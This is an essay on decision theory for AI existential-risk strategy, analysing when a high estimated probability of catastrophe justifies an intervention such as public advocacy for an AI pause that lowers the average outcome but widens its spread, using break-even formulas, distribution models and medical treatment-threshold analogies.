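# When a High Probability of AI Catastrophe Justifies an Intervention That Usually Makes Things Worse

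## The argument for desperate measures and what it assumes

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence expect it to end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. They call the probability of that outcome p(doom). If p(doom) is very high, an intervention that usually makes matters worse does most of its damage in cases that would have ended in disaster anyway, and the few cases in which it prevents disaster may outweigh that damage. Ice hockey coaches reason this way when their team is a goal down in the last minutes and they replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. On average the team then concedes more goals than it scores, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one, and the chance of an equalizer goes up.

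Whether the same reasoning works for AI depends partly on how likely catastrophe is and how often the intervention would help or hurt. It also depends on what people mean when they support an intervention despite granting that it has "negative expectation". The phrase has several meanings, and under one of them the argument fails no matter how likely catastrophe is.

### The exchange of September 2023

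The question in this form comes from a week-long debate about pausing AI development, held in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Some contributors wanted an immediate halt. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) opposed any pause. A pseudonymous AI safety researcher took a middle position, arguing that governments should make developers stop once tests show that a system has dangerous abilities, but that campaigners should not try to build public pressure for a pause, because companies under that pressure would work at looking safe rather than being safe.

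One commenter liked the points against public advocacy but remained unconvinced because of pessimism. The commenter wrote that someone in a gloomier state of mind does not "mind trying more desperate measures".

The researcher had heard this argument many times and did not see how it was supposed to work. The baseline has to be very bad before it makes sense to add an intervention that is harmful on average and highly variable in its results, and the researcher suggested that somebody build mathematical models to find out when it does. As a separate objection, the reply called such interventions uncooperative. Similar advice was already circulating. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* repeats a list that advises against acting rashly or unilaterally, first drawn up after April 2022, when several events had made many people much more pessimistic. The commenter was not campaigning for anything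 hard to reverse and regretted not having made that clear.

A few replies later the researcher tried to write the pessimist's argument down. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Public advocacy lowers the expected quality of the measures that humanity takes against AI catastrophe.
2. Public advocacy also makes extreme results more likely. One of them is a complete ban on AI, which seems impossible without public pressure.
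3. The quality needed to avoid doom is far higher than the quality humanity will reach by default.
4. Therefore public advocacy lowers p(doom), even though it makes the safety effort worse on average.

Let Q be the quality of the safety effort, measured on a single scale, and let T be the survival threshold, the level that Q must reach for humanity to survive. Nobody knows Q in advance, so it has an average and a spread (its standard deviation). A high-variance intervention is one that increases the spread. The first premise is about the average of Q, the second is about its spread, and the third is that T is well above the average.

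In the simplest case where the argument works, Q runs from 0 to 100 and T is 80. Suppose that without the intervention Q will certainly be 40, so humanity is lost. The intervention gives a 10% chance of raising Q to 90 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 30. It reduces average Q from 40 to 36 but raises the probability of survival from zero to 10%, so only someone who values Q for its own sake would reject it.

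### What the argument leaves out

However, the three premises do not entail the conclusion. Suppose T is still 80, and by default Q has a 90% chance of being 40 and a 10% chance of being 85. The average is 44.5, the standard deviation is 13.5, and humanity survives one time in ten. Suppose the intervention replaces this with even odds of 10 and 70. The average falls to 40, the standard deviation more than doubles to 30, and T is still far above the average. All three premises are true, but the intervention has raised p(doom) from 90% to 100%.

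The new spread doesn't help because it lies below the threshold. Outcomes of 10 and 70 are far apart, but both are below 80, and a large improvement that stops short of T saves nobody. The argument also needs the premise that the intervention puts more probability above the threshold than it removes from there. In the researcher's version, the possible ban on AI is the implicit reason to believe this premise. If a public campaign can produce a ban that works, and nothing else can, then the extra spread extends above the threshold. If the most a campaign can achieve is a clumsy moratorium that collapses after two years, then the campaign's high variance doesn't raise the chance of reaching T.

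The commenter and the researcher came close to this point without settling it. The commenter thought optimists relied on an improbable world where the institutions around AI suddenly turn out saner than their record suggests. The researcher replied that advocacy relies on the *public* turning out saner than its record suggests, and asked what the difference was. The commenter answered that they hoped to get lucky with the public but did not expect to, whereas optimists seem to expect their luck. This honestly describes a high-variance bet, but it doesn't include the estimate the argument needs of how often such luck occurs.

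The setup also assumes that survival depends on a single threshold. Real outcomes come in degrees, and some measures may protect against one route to catastrophe but not another. Finally, the setup assumes that the intervention changes Q but not T. The researcher's post describes a hypothetical case in which T would change too. Suppose the public turns against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and policymakers load it with burdensome rules. Companies might then turn to systems that improve themselves automatically, which the researcher expects to be much worse for safety. Humanity would then need a better safety effort to have the same chance of survival, which means T would have risen. An intervention that raises T can lose lives even if it also raises Q.

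The commenter also probably never held the argument in this form. Asked directly whether the reconstruction was right, they neither accepted nor rejected it. They argued instead that ambitious measures probably need some public pressure, that a crude demand to stop may be good enough as a first step, and that a delay of several years is worth a great deal to people who are alive now. In their later numerical illustration, successful advocacy *raised* the total probability of doom from 82% to 89% and gained five safe years. That argument accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for time, and it doesn't depend on variance. The reconstructed argument is therefore more the critic's than the commenter's. It still deserves attention because the researcher was right that people often appeal to desperation, and this is the most natural way to turn that appeal into a claim that can be true or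 false.

### Two rules of thumb

The researcher then offered two cut-offs. With a p(doom) below 50%, advocating for high-variance interventions with negative expected value seems "crazy". Between 50% and about 90%, it still seems pretty unreasonable as a first guess, though that could change depending on how much the intervention lowers the average outcome and how much it increases the variance.

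Neither number came with a derivation, though 50% has a plausible rationale. If outcomes are distributed symmetrically, a p(doom) below 50% means that the average outcome already clears the threshold, and widening the spread mostly raises the chance of falling short. There is no similar rationale for 90%. It seems to reflect a judgment that interventions usually lower the average considerably and seldom widen the spread enough to compensate, which will be true of some interventions and false of others. In one of the toy cases above, for example, p(doom) is 90% and the intervention is a disaster.

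The researcher believed that only people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its very pessimistic view of AI, were gloomy enough for desperate measures to make sense. The commenter thought more people were that pessimistic, and gave a personal p(doom) of 77% or 89%, depending on how one asked. The researcher conceded that at 89% one might start to consider such interventions, with great care.

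### What p(doom) measures

One person can sincerely give both 77% and 89% because the estimate depends on how much weight they give to other people's opinions. The commenter's private view, drawn from their own reasoning about how the world works, was 89%. After taking others' opinions into account, they would bet on 77%. People who are pooling their estimates should report their private figures, since otherwise everyone's opinion gets counted several times. A person deciding what to do should use the figure they would bet on. The choice matters here because 77% is well inside the range that the researcher considered unreasonable, while 89% is at its edge.

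"The probability of doom" has a second, more harmful ambiguity. It may mean the probability if nobody acts, or the probability given everything that people will in fact do. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* separates the two and proposes a test for whether the public has any reason to take the matter seriously: p(doom) should be above 5% without action and below 95% with it. The separation is right, but the test is too weak for choosing between actions. A problem with a p(doom) of 50% either way passes, even though acting on it achieves nothing. The choice should depend on the difference between the two probabilities. The researcher's post made the same point about pauses. More or less optimism about AI would not change its recommendation, because the decision depends on whether a pause lets humanity do better than it otherwise would. The post made an exception for somebody extremely confident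 that attempts to make AI safe will fail, who might reasonably welcome even a badly designed temporary pause.

Suppose a person thinks doom is 90% likely without some campaign and 60% likely with it, and gives even odds on whether the campaign will happen. Asked for a single number, this person should say

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

The decision depends on two probabilities, and neither is 75%. Someone who heard only that figure and applied the researcher's cut-offs would call the campaign unreasonable, even though by the person's own beliefs it cuts the risk by a third. To avoid this, let p be the probability of existential catastrophe from AI *if nobody makes the intervention in question* and everyone otherwise acts as they would in that case. The probability of survival is then S = 1 − p. The distinction can matter a great deal for a mass campaign or an international treaty, but it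 hardly matters for one individual's private choices, since almost nobody can noticeably change the total risk alone.

People also disagree about what counts as doom and by when. Some count only human extinction. Others include a future in which humans survive but have no say over anything important, and some count only what happens within a generation of the arrival of superhuman AI. Two people who both say 40% may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes over different periods.

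Recent estimates cover almost the whole range. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forecast from 2026, gives 42.22% on the forecaster's own reasoning and 17.42% all things considered. The latter figure had risen mostly because the forecaster decided to discount their own reasoning less heavily than before. New evidence, including a year of rapid progress in AI agents and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics, accounted for a modest part of the rise. In a debate on the interview show Doom Debates, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. The show's host says that more than a third of its guests do not accept that the answer lies between 10% and 90%. Under the researcher's rules of thumb, only Tegmark's estimate is high enough for the argument for desperate measures to apply, since both of the 2026 forecaster's figures fall short.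 People can cross a cut-off without learning any new facts about AI if they change how much weight they give their own reasoning relative to other people's.

### Four meanings of "negative expectation"

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that pays $10 one time in four and otherwise costs $2 has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = $1. The bet usually loses, but it is still worth taking for anyone who can afford the loss.

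In the AI case, we can start by supposing that only survival matters, with survival worth 1 and doom worth 0. Expected value is then S × 1 + p × 0, or S. Expected quality is the average of Q, which counts an improvement from 20 to 30 the same as one from 75 to 85. With T at 80, only the second improvement changes the outcome from doom to survival. An action can therefore lower the average of Q and still raise the expected value. Much of the confusion over "negative expectation" comes from not saying which quantity is being averaged. At least four such quantities appeared in the 2023 debate.

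**A lower average of Q** is the meaning used in the researcher's reconstruction, and the one "negative-expectation intervention" will have from here on. The toy case in which the average fell from 40 to 36 and survival rose to 10% shows that such an action can be worth taking. But whether an intervention is negative in this sense depends on how one numbers the scale, a weakness that the debaters did not address. If we relabel the best outcome in the same case 200 instead of 90, and move the threshold up to 150 so that it still separates the same outcomes, the intervention gives an average of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 47, against 40 without it. Its expectation is now positive, even though the outcomes themselves are the same and survival is still 10%. Anyone who calls an intervention negative in this sense therefore needs to explain what a unit of quality is.

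**Harm in the most likely world.** In the researcher's most exasperated passage, the pessimist admits that an action raises the risk "in a typical world" and points to a tiny slice of worlds where it makes the difference. This too can be consistent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that circumstances are such that the action lowers the probability of survival by 1 percentage point, and a 5% chance that they are such that it raises it by 30 points. The average effect is

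0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 30 = +0.55 points,

so the action helps overall while almost certainly doing harm. The researcher allowed that reasoning of this kind could be true and said that it raised a lot of red flags. The suspicion is fair. If the favorable circumstances have a probability of 3% and not 5%, the average effect drops to −0.07 points, and few people can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance in a matter like this. The commenter had a different complaint, which was that the description begs the question. A pessimist thinks the typical world is the one where things are going badly and institutions are failing, and that the world in which the action does harm is the unusual one.

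**Harm as judged by someone less pessimistic.** Two people may agree on every effect of the action and disagree only about which circumstances they are in. Suppose making AI safe is either hard or manageable. If it is hard, the action raises the probability of survival from 2% to 8%. If it is manageable, the action spoils work that was going well and lowers the probability from 90% to 80%. Someone who is 90% sure that the problem is hard has a p(doom) of about 89% and expects the action to raise the probability of survival by 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4 percentage points. Someone who gives the hard case only 20% has a p(doom) of about 28% and expects the action to lower it by 6.8 points. Each judgment is right given that person's beliefs. The second person may well be justified in protesting that the first is ruining everyone else's work, but the protest does not show that the first has miscalculated.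 It raises the question of what people should do when their beliefs differ this much and the action affects them all.

**A lower total expected value.** Now count everything: survival, the costs of the action, its effects on people alive today, and other catastrophes it might bring about. Write S₀ and S₁ for the probabilities of survival without and with the intervention, V for how much better survival is than doom, and E for the net value of all the other effects. The intervention changes total expected value by

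(S₁ − S₀) × V + E.

If this sum is negative, the action is not worth taking, whatever p is. A person who says "the total expected value is negative, but I think we are doomed anyway" is counting the doom twice, because their p is already included in the sum through S₀ and S₁. A pessimist may get a positive total where an optimist gets a negative one, but then the pessimist should deny that the action has negative expectation in this sense and argue about the estimates. The only other way to defend the action is to give up expected value as the standard for choosing, which is a much larger step than anyone took in the exchange.

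The last term, E, can decide the matter in either direction. Belrose argued that a global pause would be net-negative in expectation even if governments could establish one, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which is also an existential catastrophe. With invented numbers, suppose a pause lowers the probability of AI doom by 3 points but adds a 5-point chance of a tyranny about as bad as doom. S goes up, but the total is still negative, and it would stay negative even at a p(doom) of 95% if those two effects stayed the same size. In the commenter's illustration, S instead falls from 18% to 11%, while E includes five more years of life for people who would otherwise have died early. Whether that total is positive depends on how much weight one gives to people now living compared with everyone who might come after them, and a pessimist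 and an optimist can disagree about that for reasons unrelated to AI.

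## The simplest condition: worlds saved against worlds lost

For now, we consider only the intervention's effect on survival. Someone with a p(doom) of 89% can picture 10,000 equally likely courses of events, of which 8,900 end in doom without the intervention and 1,100 do not. The intervention may save some of the 8,900 and ruin some of the 1,100. In the rest, it makes no difference to survival.

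Let the rescue rate, r, be the share of otherwise doomed worlds that the intervention saves, and let the harm rate, h, be the share of otherwise surviving worlds that it dooms. The saved worlds make up rp of the total and the ruined ones h(1 − p), so the probability of survival changes by

rp − h(1 − p).

This is positive when rp is larger than h(1 − p). Dividing both sides by r(1 − p) turns the condition into p/(1 − p) > h/r. The left side is the odds of doom, so the intervention helps when the odds of doom exceed the ratio of the harm rate to the rescue rate. Solving for p gives the break-even p(doom):

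p* = h/(h + r).

Suppose a campaign would doom 10% of the worlds that were going to survive and save 1% of the worlds that were not. Then p* is 0.10/0.11, or 90.9%. The campaign is ten times as likely to doom a world that would have survived as to save one that would not, so doomed worlds have to be ten times as common as surviving ones for the campaign to break even.

| p(doom) | Saved, per 10,000 worlds | Ruined, per 10,000 worlds | Change in the probability of survival |
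|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | −4.5 points |
| 77% | 77 | 230 | −1.5 points |
| 89% | 89 | 110 | −0.2 points |
| 95% | 95 | 50 | +0.45 points |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | +0.9 points |

As p(doom) rises from 77% to 99%, the number of worlds the campaign saves grows by less than a third, while the number it ruins falls from 230 to 10. A higher p(doom) therefore strengthens the case for this campaign mainly by leaving fewer worlds for it to ruin. Even at a p(doom) of 100%, the campaign could raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, whereas at a low p(doom) it could lower that chance by nearly 10.

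### What the rules of thumb assume

The researcher's two cut-offs from 2023 amount to guesses about h/r. A break-even of 50% means that h equals r, and a break-even of 90% means that h is nine times r. Anyone who calls these interventions crazy at every p(doom) below 50% assumes that none of them has a rescue rate above its harm rate. A presumption against them up to 90% makes sense if most have a harm rate at least nine times their rescue rate.

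That may be true of many reckless schemes, but it doesn't follow from a lower average quality of the safety effort, since much of the drop may occur in worlds that were doomed anyway. Whenever r exceeds h, the break-even point is below 50%. If r is 10% and h is 2%, p* is 16.7%, so even the 2026 forecaster whose considered p(doom) was 17.42% should very slightly favor the intervention.

The commenter's two estimates, 77% and 89%, correspond to odds of about 3.3 and 8.1. The campaign in the table has an h/r of 10, so it fails the condition at either estimate. Only interventions with a ratio between 3.3 and 8.1 pass at 89% but fail at 77%.

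The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* challenges readers to name a project that they would firmly reject if p(doom) were 1–10% and support if it were 90–99%. Any project with h/r between about 0.11 and 9 fits, provided h and r stay the same as p changes. The post's argument is stronger for projects that can hardly backfire. If h is zero and r is not, the project raises the probability of survival at every p(doom) above zero. One commenter, who works on setting priorities, replied that good estimates of p(doom) are critical to "determining the signs of interventions". That is right for interventions that can backfire, but p alone does not determine the sign. With h at 10% and r at 0.05%, an intervention lowers the probability of survival even at a p(doom) of 99%.

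### The tiny slice of worlds

The pessimist's appeal to a tiny slice of worlds where the action makes the difference is a special case of the same calculation. Suppose that with probability q the intervention secures survival outright, and that otherwise it cuts the probability of survival by a share h. The probability of survival becomes

q + (1 − q)(1 − h)(1 − p).

A doomed world escapes only if it falls within the slice, so the rescue rate is q. A surviving world comes to grief only if it falls outside the slice, so the harm rate is (1 − q)h, slightly below h. The break-even point is therefore

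p* = (1 − q)h / [(1 − q)h + q].

With q at 1% and h at 10%, this comes to 0.099/0.109, or 90.8%, almost the same as before.

The formula assumes that the slice is equally common among doomed and surviving worlds. "Made the difference" could also be read literally, so that the slice is 1% of all worlds, every one of them otherwise doomed. The intervention then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival whatever p is, and removes 10% of the chance that was already there, so it breaks even when p is exactly 90%.

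On either reading, the small size of the slice is not an objection in itself. If q is only 0.1% and h is only 1%, p* is still 90.9%. A tiny chance of rescue can justify an action whose typical harm is also tiny, but not one that typically destroys a tenth of humanity's chances, unless those chances are already below about one in ten.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The treatment helps some patients who have it and harms some who don't, so it is worth giving once the disease is likely enough. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this treatment threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient with the disease and H is the net harm of treating a patient without it.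 This equals H/(H + B), which is h/(h + r) in different letters. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers the case where a test is available and derives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

The treatment threshold can be very low. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) calculates it for feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso. The paper assumes that the drug kills one patient in 10,000 and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of the children under five who have it and 0.14% of older patients. Counting deaths alone, a nurse with no test should treat a young child once the probability of malaria exceeds 0.3%, and an older patient once it exceeds 7.1%. The threshold can also be very high.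 *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, which doctors will not start until they are nearly certain of the diagnosis. The campaign in the table, with its break-even of 90.9%, is closer to the chemotherapy case.

Bisoffi and colleagues also show how much other costs can matter. When they included the price of the drug and valued a death averted at €3,150, the threshold for older patients rose from 7.1% to 52.5%. At €525 the drug was not worth its price even for a patient who certainly had malaria. Something similar happens in the AI case when the other effects come back in. With V for the value of survival over doom and E for the net value of everything else, the break-even point becomes

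p* = (h − E/V)/(h + r).

If the side effects of the campaign in the table are as bad as losing half a percentage point of survival, p* rises from 90.9% to 95.5%. If they are worse than losing 1 point, no p(doom) is high enough, because the campaign can gain at most 1 point. Good side effects, such as extra years of life for people now living, lower the threshold in the same way.

The medical literature also contains a warning about double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had one blood clot and may have another. In a trial, 7.1% of patients who did not take the drug rivaroxaban had a second clot. The drug prevented 81% of these clots, and Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The risk here is 7.1%, so the drug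 is worth taking. But a doctor who treats the second clot as "the disease", and also multiplies the benefit of the drug by the 7.1% risk of a clot, counts that risk twice. This raises the threshold to 83%, and the doctor withholds the drug.

It is easy to make the same mistake with doom, which is an outcome and not an underlying condition. If p(doom) is 50% and a campaign would save 1% of *all* worlds, it would save 2% of the doomed ones, so r is 2%. Someone who sets r to 1% and then multiplies by p wrongly halves the benefit.

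### Why the two rates are so hard to know

Bisoffi and colleagues based their figure for the drug's harm on trials with more than 20,000 patients, which recorded very few deaths and none clearly due to the drug. There is no such evidence for r and h in the AI case. Mueller and Pearl (2022) point out in *Personalized Decision Making* that nobody can both give a patient a treatment and withhold it, so researchers have to infer individual responses from data on a population. There is only one humanity, so there is no population from which to infer r and h. The researcher in the 2023 debate relied instead on analogies, such as environmental campaigns that produced showy measures of doubtful value, and the troubled histories of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. These analogies may show that a campaign can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for putting h at 10% rather than 2%.

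*On the Probability of Immunity* (Peña, 2023) sorts patients with a deadly disease into four types: those who survive with or without treatment, those who die either way, those who survive only if treated, and those who die only if treated. Even a perfect trial shows how much larger the third group is than the fourth, but generally not the size of either. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) takes an example from this literature in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. The treatment may therefore benefit 28% of patients and harm nobody, or benefit 49% and harm 21%, or anything in between.

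For patients like those in the trial this hardly matters, since treatment raises the recovery rate by 28 points in either case, but it matters a great deal for a patient whose chance of recovering without treatment is different. In this trial 79% of patients would not recover without treatment. If the treatment harms nobody, r is 35%, and h and p* are both zero. If it benefits 49% and harms 21%, r is 62%, h is 100% and p* is 62%. A patient with a 40% chance of not recovering untreated should accept the treatment in the first case and refuse it in the second, assuming that the rates carry over. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist about AI need to know r and h separately to tell whether their different values of p should lead them to different decisions. Dawid and Senn (2023) note in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that even extensive data on other patients will not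 fully determine the probabilities of benefit and harm.

The split also matters to people who think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Watson and Beckers examine a rule under which a doctor treats only if the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm by some factor, such as three. For the campaign in the table, a factor of three would raise p* from 90.9% to 96.8%. Dawid and Senn reject such rules and would have doctors consider only the average effect. The simple inequality is consistent with their view because it gives equal weight to a world ruined and a world saved.

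Chance makes the rates even harder to define. A large campaign would change many details of history, and some worlds would switch between survival and doom by accident. Suppose a campaign only redrew the outcome at random, with p(doom) staying at 90%. It would save 10% of the doomed worlds and ruin 90% of the surviving ones, and the two effects would cancel. Anyone estimating r and h should leave out these accidental switches. Otherwise both rates will look large, and p* will move toward the estimator's initial p(doom).

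People also apply thresholds inconsistently. Jacobs and colleagues asked postgraduate students, most of them doctors, when they would start treatment for a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis. Their threshold was about 50% when they listed and weighed the harms on each side, but about 36% when they made decisions about individual patient profiles. If people do the same with AI, someone facing a vivid emergency may intervene at a lower probability than their own weighing of the harms would support.

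### When pessimism lowers the rescue rate

So far p has varied while r and h stayed fixed. Holding r and h fixed often makes the argument for desperate measures look better than it is, because the reasons for pessimism may also be reasons to expect the intervention to fail.

The 2023 commenter's 89%, for example, came largely from the view that humans have never been in control of history, that new technology tends to strengthen destructive competition, and that a good outcome with AI would take an immense feat of coordination. But stopping AI development through public pressure would also take a feat of coordination. The researcher said that competition gets worse as the number of actors grows, and asked how safety tests on a tightly controlled project would address that. The commenter answered that the tests would keep the project from creating a dangerous system by accident, and that competition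 was only part of the worry. They also expected AI to be hard to make safe and its abilities to grow very fast near the end. The answer is reasonable, but it means the rescue rate depends on which of these worries accounts for the 89%.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses a city council to illustrate the general problem. A campaigner may put even odds on a bill because the members are undecided, or because the mayor has already settled the matter and the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying the members is more promising in the first case. The paper applies the same idea to human survival, where a 50% credence may partly reflect uncertainty about whether survival is nearly guaranteed or nearly impossible.

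This can completely undo the argument for desperate measures. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the situation is hopeless, meaning that doom is certain and no intervention would help. In the remaining 10%, the chances are even, and the campaign saves 1% of the doomed worlds and ruins 10% of the others. This person's p(doom) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. The campaign changes nothing in the hopeless cases and lowers the probability of survival by 4.5 points in the rest, so overall it *lowers* that probability by 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points. The table gives a gain of 0.45 points at the same p(doom) because it applies the 1% rescue rate to all doomed worlds. Here the overall rescue rate is only about 0.05%, which puts p* at 99.5%. Becoming 99% sure of hopelessness would shrink the loss to 0.045 points, but no degree of certainty would turn it into a gain. People who are pessimistic only because they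 think nothing can work have no more reason to support the campaign than someone who puts p(doom) at 50%.

Few pessimists are quite like that. Forethought regards survival as less predetermined than the quality of the future that would follow it, partly because past nuclear near misses seem to show that survival was not guaranteed. Some kinds of pessimism are also compatible with a high rescue rate. Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 95% and h at 10%. One thinks governments can't act together and gives a campaign for a ban a rescue rate of 0.1%. The other thinks governments could enforce a ban but that nobody will learn to control superhuman systems in time, and gives the campaign 5%. The campaign lowers the probability of survival by 0.4 percentage points on the first person's estimates and raises it by more than 4 on the second's.

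## Why a wider spread of outcomes can outweigh a worse average

The rescue and harm rates are guesses, and nobody has data to check them against. The 2023 reconstruction suggests avoiding them by describing an intervention by its effect on the average and spread of Q, the quality of the safety effort. Survival then depends on how much of the distribution of Q lies above the threshold T. To calculate this, we need to assume a shape for the distribution. The simplest choice is the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which most outcomes lie near the average and extreme ones are rare.

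Suppose T is 80 and, by default, Q has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so if Q is normally distributed, the probability of survival is 6.7%. An intervention lowers the average to 40 but raises the standard deviation to 30. The threshold is now 40 points above the average instead of 30, but that is only 1.33 standard deviations, so the probability of survival rises to 9.1%.

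### The threshold model

Let d be the distance from the average up to T, in standard deviations. If the average is above T, d is negative. Φ(d) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point d standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1%, Φ(2) is 97.7% and Φ(−1) is 15.9%. Doom means that Q is below T, so p = Φ(d).

Now let the intervention lower the average by a standard deviations and multiply the spread by k. The threshold is then d + a of the old standard deviations above the average. Each new standard deviation is worth k old ones, so the new distance is (d + a)/k and the new probability of doom is Φ((d + a)/k). Because Φ always increases with d, survival becomes more likely exactly when the distance shrinks:

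(d + a)/k < d.

Multiplying by k and subtracting d gives a < (k − 1)d. If k is greater than 1, this means

d > a/(k − 1),

and the break-even p(doom) is therefore

p* = Φ(a/(k − 1)).

The fraction a/(k − 1) is the drop in the average divided by the increase in the spread. In the example both are 10 points, so the intervention breaks even when d is 1 and p(doom) is 84.1%. In the model's terms, a is 0.5 and k is 1.5. With the same a and k, different starting points give these results:

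| p(doom) without the intervention | d | Survival without it | Survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | 80% | 59.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 36.9% |
| 77% | 0.74 | 23% | 20.4% |
| 84.1% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 89% | 1.23 | 11% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1% | 3.0% |

The 2023 commenter's two estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. At 89%, their private view, this intervention raises the probability of survival by 1.5 percentage points. At 77%, the figure they would bet on, the intervention lowers that probability by 2.6 points, so on that estimate they should turn it down.

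### How much extra spread it takes

The next table gives p* for other combinations of a and k.

| Drop in the average, a | k = 1.1 | k = 1.25 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.5% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | above 99.99% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

The researcher's second cut-off, 90%, corresponds to a drop in the average that is 1.28 times the increase in the spread.

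Q is uncertain for many reasons besides the campaign, such as how hard it is to make AI safe and who happens to be in charge of the leading companies. If the campaign's effect is independent of all that, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. To multiply the total spread by 1.5, which is what a k of 1.5 means, the campaign must then add more uncertainty than everything else combined, with a standard deviation 1.12 times as large. A campaign that added half as much uncertainty as everything else would still be very consequential, but its k would be only 1.12. If it also lowered the average by half a standard deviation, p* would be about 99.999%, so it would help only if humanity's chances were already worse than about 1 in 90,000. To break even at a p(doom) of 90%, it could lower the average by no more than about 0.15 standard deviations.

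An intervention with a clearly bad average therefore needs to dominate the uncertainty about the outcome before its variance can redeem it.

At the other extreme, the model overstates the probability of survival when k is large. As k grows, the new distance (d + a)/k shrinks toward zero and the probability of survival approaches 50%, however bad things were before. In the model, an intervention that lowered the average by five standard deviations and multiplied the spread by ten would raise the probability of survival from 1% to 23%. That figure is not credible for an intervention so disruptive. It arises because the normal distribution is symmetric, which makes extreme successes as likely as extreme failures. Real disruption probably produces far more failures, so large values of k deserve suspicion even from people who accept the rest of the model.

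### Why the break-even point is never below 50% in this model

The researcher's first cut-off is better justified than the second. If p(doom) is 50% or less, then d is zero or negative. Dividing a negative d by a k greater than 1 raises it toward zero, and adding a/k raises it further. So (d + a)/k is greater than d, and the probability of doom goes up. At a p(doom) of 50% or below, no intervention that lowers the average and widens the spread can reduce the probability of doom, however small a is or large k is.

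The proof works for any symmetrical distribution, not just the normal, provided that the intervention only shifts and stretches it. The break-even point varies a little with the distribution. With a at 0.5 and k at 1.5, it is 79% if Q is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, and 88% if Q follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

Optimists can also have good reason to accept a worse average, if the intervention makes the outcome more predictable. When k is less than 1, the spread narrows, and by the same algebra the intervention helps if d is below −a/(1 − k). For example, an intervention that lowers the average by half a standard deviation but also halves the spread raises the probability of survival if p(doom) is below 15.9%. At a p(doom) of 10%, it raises that probability from 90% to 94.1%.

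### The crossing rule

For distributions of any shape, let F₀ and F₁ be the distribution functions of Q without and with the intervention, so that F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the probabilities that Q falls below x. The intervention helps when F₁(T) is less than F₀(T), because these are the probabilities of doom with and without it.

A break-even p(doom) exists if the two functions cross only once, with F₁ above F₀ to the left of the crossing and below it to the right. The intervention then helps whenever T lies to the right of the crossing point x*, and

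p* = F₀(x*).

In the first example the functions cross at 70, which is one standard deviation above the default average of 50, so p* is again 84.1%. People who agree about the two distributions but disagree about T can read off their different verdicts from the same pair of curves. (Being unsure about T is a further complication.)

This rule avoids the problem with numbering the scale of Q. Relabeling the outcomes without changing their order moves the threshold and the crossing point together and leaves every probability unchanged.

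The functions can also cross more than once. In the earlier counterexample, Q had a 90% chance of being 40 and a 10% chance of being 85, and the intervention replaced this with even odds of 10 and 70. If T is 60, the intervention raises the probability of survival from 10% to 50%. If T is 80, the intervention lowers that probability from 10% to zero. The default p(doom) is 90% in both cases, so no break-even p(doom) exists, and someone who knows only that doom is 90% likely cannot tell whether to intervene. The intervention has the same average (40) and standard deviation (30) as in the normal example, where it raised the probability of survival to 9.1%.

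### How skew breaks the 50% floor

Suppose that by default Q is normal with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that T is 45. Then p(doom) is 31%. An intervention has a 90% chance of adding 5 points to Q and a 10% chance of subtracting 50. Requiring companies to share their safety research might have effects like these, if sharing usually helps a little but occasionally gives away something dangerous. The average falls to 49.5 and the standard deviation nearly doubles, to 19.3. Yet the probability of survival rises from 69.1% to 75.7%, because the usual small improvement lifts many outcomes over the threshold, and this raises the probability of survival more than the rare disaster lowers it. The intervention breaks even when p(doom) is about 16%.

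With the skew reversed, the intervention has a 90% chance of subtracting 6 points and a 10% chance of adding 49. The average and standard deviation are the same as before, but p* is now about 86%.

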